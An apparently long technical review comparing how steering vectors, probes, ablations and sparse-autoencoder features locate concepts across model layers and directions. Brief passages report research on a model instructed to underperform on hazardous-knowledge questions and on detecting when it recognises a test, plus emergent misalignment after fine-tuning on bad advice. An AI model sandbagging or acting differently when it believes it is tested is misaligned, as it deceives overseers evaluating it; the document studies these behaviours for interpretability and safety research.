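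There are three common ways to compare two curves. The simplest is the distance between their peaks. The second is the overlap between the layers where each curve reaches at least 90% of its maximum. For probes, the threshold should be 90% of the maximum gain over guessing, because an accuracy of 0.86 is more than 90% of a 0.95 peak but only 80% of the way to it from a guessing accuracy of 0.50. The third is the Spearman rank correlation, which ranks the layers on each curve and measures how well the rankings match, from −1 to 1. It uses the whole curve, but neighbouring layers have similar activations, so a correlation over 13 layers rests on far fewer than 13 independent observations.

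### Why a match can be cheap

The residual stream carries information forward, so once a concept is readable it tends to stay readable. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, Scherbakov and colleagues used their mean-difference vectors to distinguish stories about a concept from stories about its opposite. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. With only the first 64 tokens, AUROC reached 0.95 at blocks 18 to 27. With 128 tokens, it reached 0.95 at every block from 1 to 36. On longer texts, AUROC therefore has no meaningful peak across blocks, and its highest point can fall near the steering peak by chance.

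SAE curves often have too few points to locate the best layer. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) reports SAE steering results for layers 6, 14, 23, 32 and 40 of Gemma-2-9B. If layer 14 is the best of these five, the true peak could lie anywhere from layer 7 to layer 22. Each layer also has its own SAE, so a dip in the curve may come from a badly trained SAE.

Most methods also tend to select layers in the middle of the network, and researchers often test only those layers. If two methods each picked one of ten middle layers at random, they would pick the same layer 10% of the time, layers one apart 18% of the time and layers two apart 16% of the time. They would therefore be within two layers of each other 44% of the time. This figure would fall to 15% if they picked from all 32 layers of a model, and rise to 76% if they picked only from the central five of the ten.

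Other concepts give a better baseline. For discriminant validity, the steering curve for sentiment should match the probe curve for sentiment better than it matches the probe curve for formality. Otherwise, the agreement reflects a general tendency for certain layers to score high, whatever the concept. Subtracting each method's average curve over many concepts from its curve for each concept removes this tendency. If the resulting curves still match between methods, the methods agree about the concept itself.

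### Localisation and editing

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reported an early and influential negative result on editing facts. It started from causal tracing, a method that adds noise to the subject of a factual sentence so that the model loses the answer, then restores the original activations at one layer and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. Researchers had taken a large recovery as a sign that the fact was stored around that layer, and therefore as a reason to edit the weights there.

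Hase and colleagues edited facts at different layers and compared the success of each edit with the tracing result. Tracing was almost no help in choosing the layer to edit. The layer alone predicted an edit's success far better than the tracing result did. In one of several other versions of the editing task they tried, tracing was related to success, but the layer was still a much better predictor.

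So some layers were good places to edit facts in general, and locating a particular fact added little. Later work has become better at predicting the general pattern but has mostly not tested whether localisation adds anything for a particular concept.

### Predicting the steering layer from MLP writes

Scherbakov and colleagues had language models write matched stories for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, such as honesty and deception, and used the mean difference between the two sides as a vector for each pair. To explain why middle layers steered best, they looked at what each block adds to the residual stream, which they call its write. Since the stream is a sum, the mean difference at layer ℓ is also a sum:

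v_ℓ = Δe + Σ_{b<ℓ} (a_b + m_b)

Here Δe is the difference between the two sides at the input, and a_b and m_b are the differences in what attention and the MLP write at block b. The researchers then measured how far each MLP write points along the final direction v_B:

w_b = (m_b · v_B) / ‖v_B‖²

In Qwen3-8B, the median of w_b over 259 concept pairs is negative at blocks 9 to 18, so the MLPs there push against the concept. The median turns positive at block 19. The same change of sign occurs at block 15 in Llama-3.1-8B and at block 23 in gemma-2-9b.

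To predict how well steering at layer r will work, they combined these writes:

E(r) = Σ_{b≥r} w_b⁺ Π_{r≤b′<b} (1 + g_{b′})

w_b⁺ equals w_b when w_b is positive and zero otherwise. g is the MLP write at a block divided by the total that attention and the MLPs have already written along the direction. When g is negative, the block shrinks the added vector. If five blocks each shrink it by 10%, 0.9⁵, or 59%, of it is left. A vector added too early loses much of its length before it reaches the helpful blocks, and one added too late passes through few of them.

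A language model judged how strongly the steered text expressed each concept, and those judgments determined the actual best layers. The half-depth column below shows a naive rule, added for comparison.

| Model | Layers steered | Best layer | Near-peak range | Predicted best | Half depth | Best probe layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 12–24 | 19 | 16–24 | 19 | 18 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11–21 | 14 | 13–18 | 15 | 16 | 15 |
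| gemma-2-9b | 14–28 | 22 | 20–27 | 23 | 21 | 24 |

The predictions are within one layer of the best steering layer in all three models. Three random picks from the layers steered, one per model, would all be this close about 1% of the time. But always choosing the layer halfway up the network would have been off by one, two and one layers, and would have landed inside the near-peak range every time. The best probing layers, which the researchers chose by signal-to-noise ratio, are one to four layers from the best steering layers and also fall inside these ranges. The ranges cover more than half of the layers steered, so three random picks would all fall inside about 20% of the time.

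The rank correlations between E and the judged scores are stronger evidence. They are 0.93, 0.91 and 0.96, which not every hump-shaped curve would achieve. In Llama, formulas that kept only the survival of the added vector or only its amplification correlated at −0.28 and 0.45, respectively. The researchers fitted none of the terms in E to the steering results, but choosing one formula over others can be a kind of fitting, and three models is a small sample.

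These results are averages over concepts. The study also measured a direction for the situation that the two matched stories share, which is nearly at right angles to the concept direction. In Qwen, the MLPs shrink both directions and then rebuild them at nearly the same blocks. At block 10 the normalised writes are −0.096 for the situation and −0.098 for the concept, and at block 22 they are 0.045 and 0.036. The change of sign therefore seems to be a general property of the model. It may explain why steering works best in the middle blocks, but it is little evidence that a particular vector represents its concept.

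### Choosing layers for language control

*Multilingual Steering by Design* also predicts the best layers before any steering takes place, but for one family of concepts, the language in which the model writes. At each layer, the study computes a mean-difference vector for each of 21 languages and the correlations between these vectors. It then calculates

f = λ_max / Σλ

where the λ are the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. If all the vectors point the same way, f is 1, and if they are uncorrelated, it is 1/21. The rule is to steer where f crosses 0.5, on the theory that the model there has enough shared structure to write fluently and enough separate structure to tell the languages apart. The rule picks layers 14 and 23 in Gemma-2-9B and the region from 13 to 15 in Llama-3.1-8B.

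The test was to prompt the model in one language to translate an English sentence and steer it into another language. These results use SAEs trained on all 21 languages. COMET is an automatic score for translation quality, and asterisks mark the layers the rule selects.

| Model | Layer | Output in the intended language (%) | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 6 | 0.02 | 4.07 |
| | 14* | 54.38 | 73.55 |
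| | 23* | 24.33 | 58.23 |
| | 32 | 17.12 | 47.36 |
| | 40 | 0.04 | 9.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | 54.22 | 39.77 |
| | 13* | 58.24 | 66.27 |
| | 15* | 56.97 | 73.25 |
| | 19 | 24.14 | 68.65 |
| | 25 | 0.09 | 11.25 |

In Gemma, the selected layers are the best two on both measures. Two layers chosen at random from the five tested would be the best two one time in ten. The half-depth rule would pick layer 21, but steering at layer 23, the nearest one tested, produces less than half as many outputs in the intended language as steering at layer 14. The success at layer 14 is therefore more informative than a match in the exact middle would be.

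The evidence for layer 23 is weaker. With Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs, layer 32 scores higher than layer 23 on both measures. At layer 6, 74.39% of outputs are in the intended language, the highest share for any layer, though the translations are worse than at layer 14. In Llama, layer 19 has a higher COMET score than layer 13. Given these results, the paper's claim that the selected layers consistently outperform earlier and later ones is too strong.

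For Gemma, the rule picks the same two layers whether it uses raw activations or Gemma Scope features. This agreement between mean differences and SAEs is weak, because both start from the same activations. With Llama Scope, a similar public set of SAEs for Llama, f never clearly crosses 0.5, and steering with those SAEs produced the intended language at most 2.36% of the time at any layer tested. The rule correctly predicted this failure, but the study used one fixed steering coefficient for all its Llama SAEs, which may have suited this set badly.

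The best depth also depended on the task. When the steering language matched the prompt's language, the Llama results improved steadily with depth.

### Is the chosen layer better than a random one?

Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, ran a similar test on ablation, in 29 models with up to 14 billion parameters and on 17 concepts. He computed the mean difference and a separation score at every layer. The score is the distance between the averages for the two classes, divided by the spread within them. He then split the separation curve into regions at its low points. The direction rotates a lot within a region, and Henry proposed ablating just after the region ends, at what he calls the handoff layer. For the deepest region, this is the model's last layer. He measured how well the two classes still separated at the last layer, so these experiments do not show whether the model's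 behaviour changed.

Ablating at the handoff layers reduced separation more than ablating at the peaks in 341 of 493 combinations of model and concept, or 69.2%. But a handoff layer is never earlier than its peak, and a later ablation leaves the model fewer layers in which to rebuild the concept. When Henry compared the handoff layers with the same number of other layers at matched depths, ablating at the handoff layers reduced separation more in only 263 of 493 combinations, or 53.3%, which is indistinguishable from chance. He withdrew the claim that handoff layers are substantially better than others at a similar depth in the August revision of the paper.

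He also compared the handoff layers with random windows of layers of the same width, computing a fresh direction at each window. The handoff layers had a larger effect in 169 of 221 combinations of model and concept, with a median effect 1.68 times as large, but only 18.6% of the combinations were individually significant at the 5% level. In three of the 13 models (GPT-2 and two small Qwen models), they did so for only 6 of 17 concepts. Many handoff layers lie late in the network, so depth may explain part of their advantage here too.

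Henry split the examples for each concept in half and chose the handoff layer separately from each half. The two halves gave the same layer in only 55.2% of 134 combinations, so we shouldn't expect a different method to match the exact layer much more often. Choosing the layer on one half and testing it on the other hardly changed the outcome. The handoff layer beat the peak in 83.6% of combinations, compared with 84.3% when Henry used the same half for both. Near-peak ranges are therefore more meaningful than single best layers, and researchers should report how much the layer moves when they resample the data.

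Henry also cites a comparison with SAE features in Gemma-2-2b, in which both methods singled out layers 11, 15, 17 and 19. He treats it as a consistency check, and it is hard to give it more weight because Gemma-2-2b was the least stable model in his split-half tests. The two halves gave the same handoff layer for only 3 of 16 concepts.

### Why the best layers may differ

Reading, steering and ablation require different things of a layer. A probe only needs the layer to contain the information, while steering also needs later layers to use it. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* found that a good layer for reading can be a poor one for steering. In all three models that Scherbakov and colleagues studied, the best probing layer comes after the best steering layer. This may be because the blocks after the steering layer strengthen the concept, making it easier to read a little later.

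Ablation works only if the model cannot restore what the researcher removed, which favours late layers. But ablating too late can also fail. In Tigges and colleagues' study, attention copies the sentiment of an adjective to a comma. After that, removing the sentiment at the adjective may do little, even though a probe there can still detect it. The depth at which ablation stops working can therefore indicate when the model moves the information elsewhere. Ablating at every layer avoids restoration, but it gives no layer-by-layer curve to compare.

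A steering vector's success also depends on the layer and tokens it comes from. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) varied the layer where they recorded activations separately from the layer where they added the vector. Across three models, vectors from the last token of a prompt asking for a behaviour, just before the model starts to answer, succeeded 47.6% of the time on average, compared with 19.8% for vectors averaged over answers that already showed the behaviour. These figures use the best combination of layers and strength for each kind of vector, so a poor choice of layer is unlikely to explain the gap.

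Researchers should predict the order of the peaks before running the test, for example that steering will peak at the same layer as reading or slightly earlier. If two methods peak at the same layer for every concept, they may both be responding to the same general feature of the network. Peaks that are a few layers apart in the predicted order, and that shift together from concept to concept, would be better evidence of agreement.

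A poor result at some layer can also come from using the wrong direction there. In Henry's data, the mean-difference directions at the start and end of a region have an average cosine similarity of only 0.285 in absolute value. Estimates from two halves of the data at a single layer agree at about 0.97 in most of the models he checked, so noise is unlikely to explain most of the change. In a pilot he mentions on sentiment in one Qwen model, a single fixed direction had almost no steering effect in the deepest region, while directions recomputed at each layer had the strongest effect of all. The pilot covered one concept, and nobody had confirmed that the text stayed coherent at the strongest setting. Still, a researcher who used one vector at every layer could have mistaken the effect of a poorly matched vector for evidence that late layers do not steer sentiment.

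## Do the methods find the same direction?

Two methods can identify the same layer but find different directions in it. To check, researchers usually calculate the cosine similarity between a steering vector, such as the mean difference for sentiment, and every decoder direction of an SAE trained on that layer. They then rank the features by cosine and read the labels of those at the top. If the best match has a cosine of 0.6 and a label such as "praise for films", the methods seem to agree. A cosine of 0.15 is harder to interpret. The test also measures only geometry. Some high-cosine features are never active on texts about the concept, and a strongly negative cosine may not be a real match, because SAE feature activations cannot be negative.

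### How high a cosine does chance produce?

Suppose the decoder directions were random, equally likely to point any way in d dimensions. The squared cosines between a unit vector and d perpendicular axes add up to 1, so each averages 1/d. The cosine between v and a random direction therefore has a standard deviation of 1/√d, and its distribution is roughly normal with mean 0. In Gemma-2-2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, the standard deviation is 1/48, or about 0.02.

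An SAE gives chance many attempts, though. The probability that one random cosine exceeds t is roughly exp(−dt²/2), so among M directions about M·exp(−dt²/2) will exceed it. This number falls to one at

t = √(2 ln M / d)

With 16,384 features, t is √(2 × 9.70 / 2,304), or about 0.09. This slightly overestimates the average best match, which would be about 0.083. Dictionary size matters little, since 131,072 features would raise t only to 0.10. By this standard, a best match of 0.15 would be overwhelming evidence, because chance would produce a match that high in fewer than one in ten million dictionaries.

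This standard is far too lenient for real activations, which vary much more along some axes than others. If e_i is the variance along the i-th principal axis, a better guide than d is the effective dimension

d_eff = (Σ e_i)² / Σ e_i²

Two independent vectors that vary in the same uneven way have a typical cosine of about 1/√d_eff, where d_eff is the effective number of dimensions. If one axis holds 10% of the total variance, d_eff is at most 100, however many dimensions the model has. The highest cosine among 16,384 random matches could then be about 0.4.

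Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, recorded activations for 200 prompts in a Llama model with 4,096 dimensions and found only 57 to 63 axes with variance above their threshold. This suggests that the variance is concentrated in relatively few axes, but it exaggerates the concentration, since 200 prompts can reveal variance along at most 199 axes.

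In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) show that the random-direction formula can fail badly. They shuffled the labels in one model, computed the mean difference between the resulting groups, carried it into a second model with a linear map, and measured its cosine with the second model's real mean difference. Under the formula, only 5% of random cosines in thousands of dimensions should exceed about 0.03. In the ten model pairs for which they report a range, the 95th percentile of the shuffled-label cosines was between 0.12 and 0.66.

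Researchers can set an empirical baseline by computing steering vectors for, say, 100 unrelated concepts, using the same kind of template, token position and number of examples, and finding each vector's best match in the same SAE. If five of the 100 best matches have a cosine similarity of at least 0.3, a sentiment vector's best match needs to exceed 0.3 to stand out at the 5% level. Shuffling the labels gives a useful second baseline, but this measures only the effect of sampling noise and could miss, for example, a feature for the template's format that matches every vector.

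A study of emergent misalignment shows why the baseline matters. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on bad advice in one field starts to behave badly in others. The researchers subtracted a Llama model's average activations from those of a copy fine-tuned on bad medical advice, then kept the 200 features, out of 131,072, with the highest cosine similarity to the difference. These included features for villainous personas and psychological manipulation. But many of the same features also grew stronger in a copy fine-tuned on good medical advice, though less so. Part of the match came from fine-tuning in general, which the researchers could not have seen by comparing with the original model alone.

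### Does the best probe also steer best?

Probes and mean differences can disagree even when researchers compute them from the same activations. Earlier work mostly compared the two as fixed alternatives. Sadeghi and Becker instead tested a continuous family of directions between them:

w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the mean difference, I is the identity matrix, and Σ_W is the within-class covariance, which describes how activations vary among texts of the same class. When λ is very large, Σ_W has little effect and w_λ points along Δμ. When λ is small, the formula gives less weight to axes along which texts of the same class differ a lot. With enough data, the limit at λ = 0 is Fisher's linear discriminant, the direction that best separates two classes relative to the spread within them. The study had fewer examples than dimensions, so its direction at small λ is only a proxy for the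 true discriminant. The study measures λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension.

Sadeghi and Becker studied two main concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, in the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. To score a direction as a probe, they measured its AUROC on held-out data. For truthfulness, the data were answers from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, and for sentiment they were Yelp reviews. To score the direction as a steering vector, they added it to the model's activations and measured how far the model shifted towards the true answer over the best false one, or towards positive words over negative ones.

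Comparing vectors of equal length would not be fair here, because some directions disturb the model more than others. Sadeghi and Becker instead fixed the side effect on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia:

K = average of KL(p₀ ‖ p_T)

The KL divergence K measures how much the steered model's prediction for the next token, p_T, differs from the unsteered prediction, p₀, on neutral text. For each model and concept, they compared all directions at the same K, which was the value that the mean difference produced at a standard strength (between 0.0013 and 0.0028 nats). Directions with the same K could still disturb the task itself by different amounts, because K is measured only on neutral text.

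For each use, the table gives the best range, which includes every direction statistically indistinguishable from the top one. Steering effects are scaled so that the mean difference scores 1. The last column gives results for a direction chosen on half of the held-out data and tested on the other half. Where there are two numbers, the second comes from a control with matched texts.

| Concept | Model | Best for probing | Best for steering | Steering effect at λ = τ | Steering effect of the chosen direction |
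|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | τ to 3τ | 316τ | 0.21 / 0.29 | 1.01 / 1.04 |
| | Qwen | τ | 100τ to 316τ | 0.25 / 0.19 | 1.10 / 1.08 |
| | Gemma | 0.3τ to τ | 32τ | 0.64 / 1.30 | 1.07 / 1.87 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 3τ | 32τ | 0.76 / 0.22 | 1.31 / 1.03 |
| | Qwen | 3τ | 32τ | 0.79 / 0.34 | 1.56 / 1.31 |
| | Gemma | τ | 10τ to 32τ | 1.00 / 0.54 | 1.27 / 0.99 |

In all six cases, the best direction for steering is closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing is. The best probes have an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, while the mean difference scores between 0.60 and 0.89 as a probe. In Gemma, the extreme case, the mean difference barely detects truthfulness (0.596, where guessing gives 0.5) or sentiment (0.631), yet it steers both.

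Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten layers per model, with a coarser set of six directions. The best steering range was closer to the mean difference in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In 55 of these, the two ranges shared no direction, and in the other four they overlapped but the steering range extended further. The exception was an early Llama layer where the mean difference did not steer truthfulness at all. The 60 combinations come from three models and two data sets, so they provide far fewer than 60 independent confirmations.

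### Which findings are less stable?

Exactly which direction steers best depends on the set-up. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% better than the mean difference when the probe read the first 120 words of each review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and an unfinished sentence about the experience. When the probe read the steering prompt itself, the advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen.

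Matched texts had the opposite effect on truthfulness in Gemma. The direction at λ = τ, close to the best probe, steered 1.30 times as strongly as the mean difference, mainly because the mean difference's effect fell from 0.56 to 0.19 once Sadeghi and Becker removed an instruction from the prompt. Steering still worked best at 3τ to 10τ, above the best value for probing, but the mean difference would have been a poor choice for steering.

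At the main layers, no direction steered truthfulness clearly better than the mean difference, but one did at several other layers, especially in Qwen. Rotating the activation towards a direction, instead of adding the direction, also gave intermediate directions an advantage for truthfulness in Llama and Qwen. This is hard to interpret because rotation often intervened more strongly on the task texts than on the neutral sentences used to set the budget. In the four cases where rotation reached the required side effect, the two optima were in the same order as before.

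The two roles were less distinct for a third concept, whether the model lacks a correct answer to a factual question. On questions the models had previously answered incorrectly and inconsistently, steering along the probe made them decline to answer 73% to 100% as often as steering along the mean difference did.

### Filters and patterns

Sadeghi and Becker explain the gap with a result that Haufe and colleagues (2014) derived for brain imaging. A probe is a filter, a set of weights for extracting a signal from noisy measurements, whereas the mean difference is a pattern that describes how the measurements change when the signal changes. The two match only under special conditions, such as when the noise is equally strong in every direction.

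Imagine a layer with two coordinates. Let s be +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, and let n be how much longer than average the review is, in suitable units. Suppose that length is unrelated to sentiment and that the activation is

h = (s + 2n, n)

The mean difference is (2, 0), because the average length is the same in both groups. Projecting onto this direction gives s + 2n, which mixes sentiment with length. A short positive review with n = −1 scores −1 and a long negative one with n = +1 scores +1, so the negative review is wrongly ranked as more positive.

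A better probe, with weights (1, −2), returns (s + 2n) − 2n = s, which is correct for every review. The second coordinate carries no information about sentiment on its own, but it must be included to cancel the effect of length. The cosine between the probe and the mean difference is 1/√5, or about 0.45, although both are exactly right.

Multiplying a probe's weights by the covariance matrix of the activations recovers the probe's pattern. If n has variance 1 and the classes are equally common, the rows of that matrix are (5, 2) and (2, 1), and multiplying it by the weights (1, −2) gives (1, 0), the direction of the mean difference.

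In steering, adding the mean difference, (1, 0), changes the activation just as a change in sentiment would. Adding the probe direction also lowers the second coordinate, as if the review had become shorter. If later layers respond mainly to the first coordinate, a push of length one along the probe direction has only about 45% of the effect of the same push along the mean difference. But if later layers compute the first coordinate minus twice the second, the push along the probe direction has more effect. Which direction steers better depends on the later layers, so it has to be tested by experiment.

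Sadeghi and Becker tested a simple account of their own results, in which only the component of the push along Δμ changes the behaviour. The relative effect of w_λ should then be

S(λ) / S(Δμ) ≈ (a_λ / a_Δμ) · cos(w_λ, Δμ)

where S is the steering effect and a is the strength that uses up the side-effect budget. At the probe end, the cosine was 0.25 to 0.46, and the budget allowed a push 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard as for the mean difference. The predicted curves correlated with the measured ones at 0.91 to 1.00. The predicted sizes were less accurate. At λ = τ for truthfulness, the prediction was 0.33 in both Qwen and Gemma, and the measured effects were 0.25 and 0.64. In Gemma, and for sentiment in the other two models, some of the effect must come from parts of the push at right angles to Δμ.

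Carrying directions between models also shows that filters and patterns are different objects. If a linear map turns model A's activations into approximations of model B's, the same map can carry a steering vector from A to B. Carrying a probe from A to B requires the transpose of a map from B to A. When Sadeghi and Becker carried Gemma's mean differences into Llama and Qwen as steering vectors, the vectors had 62% to 81% of the effect of those models' own mean differences, compared with −13% to 7% when carried with the rule for probes.

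With the right rule for each, probes kept more of their performance than mean differences did in 11 of 12 cases. The count falls to nine on a scale that allows for AUROC being close to its ceiling. Under the study's preset criteria, nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive.

The study did not test SAE features, but the distinction should apply to them. A feature's encoder row is a filter, and its decoder direction is a pattern. Researchers should therefore compare mean differences with decoder directions and probe weights with encoder rows. A low cosine between a probe and a decoder direction may come from comparing a filter with a pattern. Converting the probe into a pattern first makes the comparison fairer, but it adds no independent evidence about the mean difference, because converting an exact discriminant returns the mean difference by algebra.

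### Do models respond to SAE directions?

Another set of experiments, which the researchers call preliminary, compared how strongly models respond to pushes along different directions. If features overlap, as the superposition hypothesis holds, later layers should learn to suppress small accidental disturbances while still responding to real features. It should therefore take a smaller push to produce a large effect along a direction the model uses than along an arbitrary one.

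The researchers built contrastive directions by taking the mean difference in activations between matched prompts, with 30 prompts in each class. They contrasted English with Mandarin text, Python with Haskell code, and male with female. At an early layer of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-1.7B, they turned the last token's activation towards each direction in small steps, keeping its length constant, and measured how far the activation near the end of the network moved. They repeated this with SAE decoder directions and with differences between the activations of random web texts for comparison.

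The contrastive directions broke through the suppression at much smaller angles than the others. SAE directions mostly behaved like random ones, whether the researchers chose the features most active on the prompt, features active on the opposite class, or random features. In Gemma, the result also held when they added the vectors without fixing the length, measured the change in the model's predictions instead, or started at a later layer.

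If SAE features were the variables that the model computes with, we would expect their directions to stand out from random ones. These results are therefore some evidence that decoder directions reflect regularities in the activations but are not the units that later layers respond to. If so, a high cosine between a steering vector and a decoder direction would reflect the data more than the model's mechanism.

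A more modest explanation is that a single SAE feature may be only a small part of the difference between English and Mandarin prompts. That difference combines many changes and leads towards activations that the model really produces for Mandarin, so the model might respond to the whole change but ignore one part of it. The researchers also did not select SAE features for their cosine with the contrastive direction, so the experiment does not show how aligned features behave. A fairer test would push along a sum of several aligned features, scaled to the same length.

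SAE features sometimes affect behaviour more than contrastive directions do. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) used a mean difference to detect whether Llama-3.3-70B was reading a test prompt or a real user's request, with an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.517 for a random control. They then told the model to underperform on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%, and tried to restore its accuracy by steering. The mean difference recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while the best SAE feature recovered 25%.

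One of the more effective features was labelled as being about Japanese emoticons, and it recovered up to 21.8%. The features for achieving the best performance and for emphasising accuracy had no significant effect. Either the emoticon label does not describe what the feature does, or steering with the feature disrupted the instruction to underperform in some unrelated way.

The comparison between the two kinds of vector is also uneven. The mean difference came from layer 23 and the SAE features from layer 50. The researchers scaled the mean difference to length one and used strengths of at most 1, which may have been too small to matter in a model of this size. Recognising a test also differs from obeying an instruction to do badly on one, so the result is weak evidence that SAE features steer better in general.

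### Several directions can steer the same behaviour

Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that a behaviour does not have a single steering direction, which would make the cosine test less informative. Adding a small push αv to the activation changes the model's output scores by approximately αJv, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to the activation. If Jn = 0 for some vector n, then v and v + n have the same effect to this approximation. If n is also at right angles to v and three times as long, the cosine between v and v + n is only 0.32, even though tests of the output could not tell them apart for small pushes.

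The algebra is correct, but the argument needs a vector n that has no effect on the model's output. Such a vector may not exist, because models have many more output tokens than dimensions. J also changes with the prompt, and n would need to have no effect for every prompt. Directions with almost no effect are much more plausible, and how much they matter has to be measured.

Venkatesh and Kurapath steered two models using vectors for five traits, such as formality and politeness. Adding a random perpendicular vector of length one to the steering vector hardly changed the trait scores of the resulting text. The average Cohen's d (the difference in means divided by the standard deviation) was about 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below their threshold of 0.2. But in a test on new prompts, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, even on prompts similar to the original ones.

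They also measured the output scores directly, this time with a perpendicular vector n as long as v. Adding n to v moved the scores by 85% to 105% as much as steering itself had in Qwen, and by 54% to 84% in Llama, so these vectors clearly affected the output. The paper emphasises that replacing v with a random vector of the same length moved the scores even further. But that random vector is √2 times as far from v as v + n is, so adding n would be expected to move the scores 0.71 times as much as the replacement did, even if perpendicular vectors were not special. The actual ratios were 0.67 to 0.73 in Qwen and 0.47 to 0.68 in Llama, so a real difference is more plausible in Llama.

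Their comparison of extraction methods addresses agreement more directly. The cosines between the mean difference and the first principal component of the activations were between −0.54 and +0.32, yet the steered texts differed by a Cohen's d of at most about 0.25. This suggests that different directions can have similar effects, but the texts would also be similar if neither vector changed the trait.

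A researcher found a vector that made a small Qwen model answer ordinary requests with Python, then searched for others that had the same effect on later activations but were perpendicular to it and to one another. At least 800 worked, in a space of 2,048 dimensions. They cannot all be weaker versions of one "code" direction, because the squared cosines between perpendicular vectors and any fixed direction add up to at most 1. So 800 of them cannot all have a cosine above 1/√800, or about 0.035, with that direction.

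However, the original vector had a length of 7, while the others needed a length of about 20 to work, and those the researcher shortened to 7 had no effect. The longer vectors may work only by pushing the model off-distribution. The search shows that producing a behaviour is not enough to identify a single direction, but it does not show that the model has 800 representations of code.

Sadeghi and Becker found a mismatch between cosine similarity and steering effect without such extreme vectors. The sentiment directions they carried from Llama and Qwen into Gemma had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own mean difference, no closer than directions from shuffled labels, but still had about 70% of its steering effect. Gemma's mean difference probably contains a large component that has little to do with sentiment but dominates the cosine. The cosines rose to as much as 0.50 from Llama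 and 0.64 from Qwen when Sadeghi and Becker compared the regularised directions w_λ, which give less weight to axes with a lot of unrelated variation.

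## Can a steering vector be rebuilt from SAE features?

The cosine test compares a steering vector with one SAE feature at a time. If the concept involves several features, none of them may match the vector well, but a weighted sum might. The reconstruction test looks for that sum:

v̂ = Σ z_i d_i

where d_i is the decoder direction of feature i and z_i is its coefficient. If a handful of features with sensible labels rebuild the sentiment vector, and the rebuilt vector steers as the original did, the SAE has provided an account of what the vector contains.

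### Three measures of success

Geometric error is the share of the vector's squared length that the sum misses:

‖v − v̂‖² / ‖v‖²

When v̂ has the length that minimizes the error, the squared error divided by the squared length of v equals one minus the squared cosine between v and v̂. For example, a cosine of 0.8 gives an error of 0.36.

The share of the steering effect that a reconstruction preserves is a separate measure from its error. Suppose v = (0.8, 0.6) and the behaviour depends only on the second coordinate. A reconstruction that recovers only the first coordinate has a squared error of 0.36 and preserves none of the effect. One that recovers only the second has a larger squared error, 0.64, but preserves all of the effect.

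The number of features matters because a large dictionary can rebuild almost any vector if enough features are used. With 16,384 directions in 2,304 dimensions, some set of 2,304 features will normally reproduce any vector exactly, provided the coefficients can be positive or negative. The best 20 of 16,384 random directions would capture only about a tenth of the vector's squared length. As with the cosine test, steering vectors for unrelated concepts, rebuilt with the same number of features, are a fairer baseline than random directions.

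### Why good SAEs can rebuild steering vectors badly

Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* describes early experiments from 2024 on GPT-2 XL. Replacing the model's activations with one SAE's output raised the model's loss only from 2.88 to 3.06, while replacing them with zeros raised it to more than 10. But a wedding steering vector rebuilt with an SAE of the same kind worked notably worse than the original at medium strengths.

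One reason is that a steering vector is a small difference between large activations. Suppose the activations have length 100 and the SAE captures 90% of their squared length. The error on each activation then has length √0.1 × 100, or about 32, which is about three times the length of a steering vector of length 10.

Averaging over many prompts would remove the error if it were random. But suppose that part of it is a linear function of the activation, Ea + c, where E is a fixed matrix and c a fixed vector. The difference between the average errors on the positive and negative prompts is then

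(E·mean(a⁺) + c) − (E·mean(a⁻) + c) = Ev

The SAE's systematic error does not shrink as the number of prompts grows. If the SAE systematically loses 40% of the sentiment direction, the rebuilt vector will be missing 40% of it too.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that a linear transformation of the activation explains a large fraction of SAE error. The remaining, nonlinear error raised the model's loss in proportion to its size. The study's best fit to reconstruction error includes a constant term, which implies that some error would remain no matter how large the SAE became.

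### Feeding the vector into the SAE

The obvious way to obtain the coefficients, passing the steering vector through the SAE's encoder as if it were an activation, is misleading. In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) showed why, using the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B and 340 pairs of prompts about corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction. One question asks whether the model consents to its helpfulness depending on the user's subscription. The two prompts in each pair contain the same question but end in different answers, A or B.

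Mayne and colleagues computed the mean difference at the answer letter from 290 pairs and kept 50 to test the steering. Steering worked best at layer 14, so they used a Gemma Scope SAE for that layer. It has 16,384 features, of which 173 are active on an average token. They then gave the same SAE a vector of zeros, which contains no concepts and so should decompose into no features.

| Feature | Activity for the corrigibility vector | Activity for the zero vector |
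|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 12695 | 22.64 | not in the top five |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |
| 15471 | not in the top five | 11.84 |

The SAE encoder maps a steering vector v to σ(W_enc v + b_enc). Because v has a much smaller norm than a typical activation, the bias b_enc largely determines the result. Features 4888 and 15603 ranked first and second for all seven behaviours that Mayne and colleagues tested, including sycophancy and refusal.

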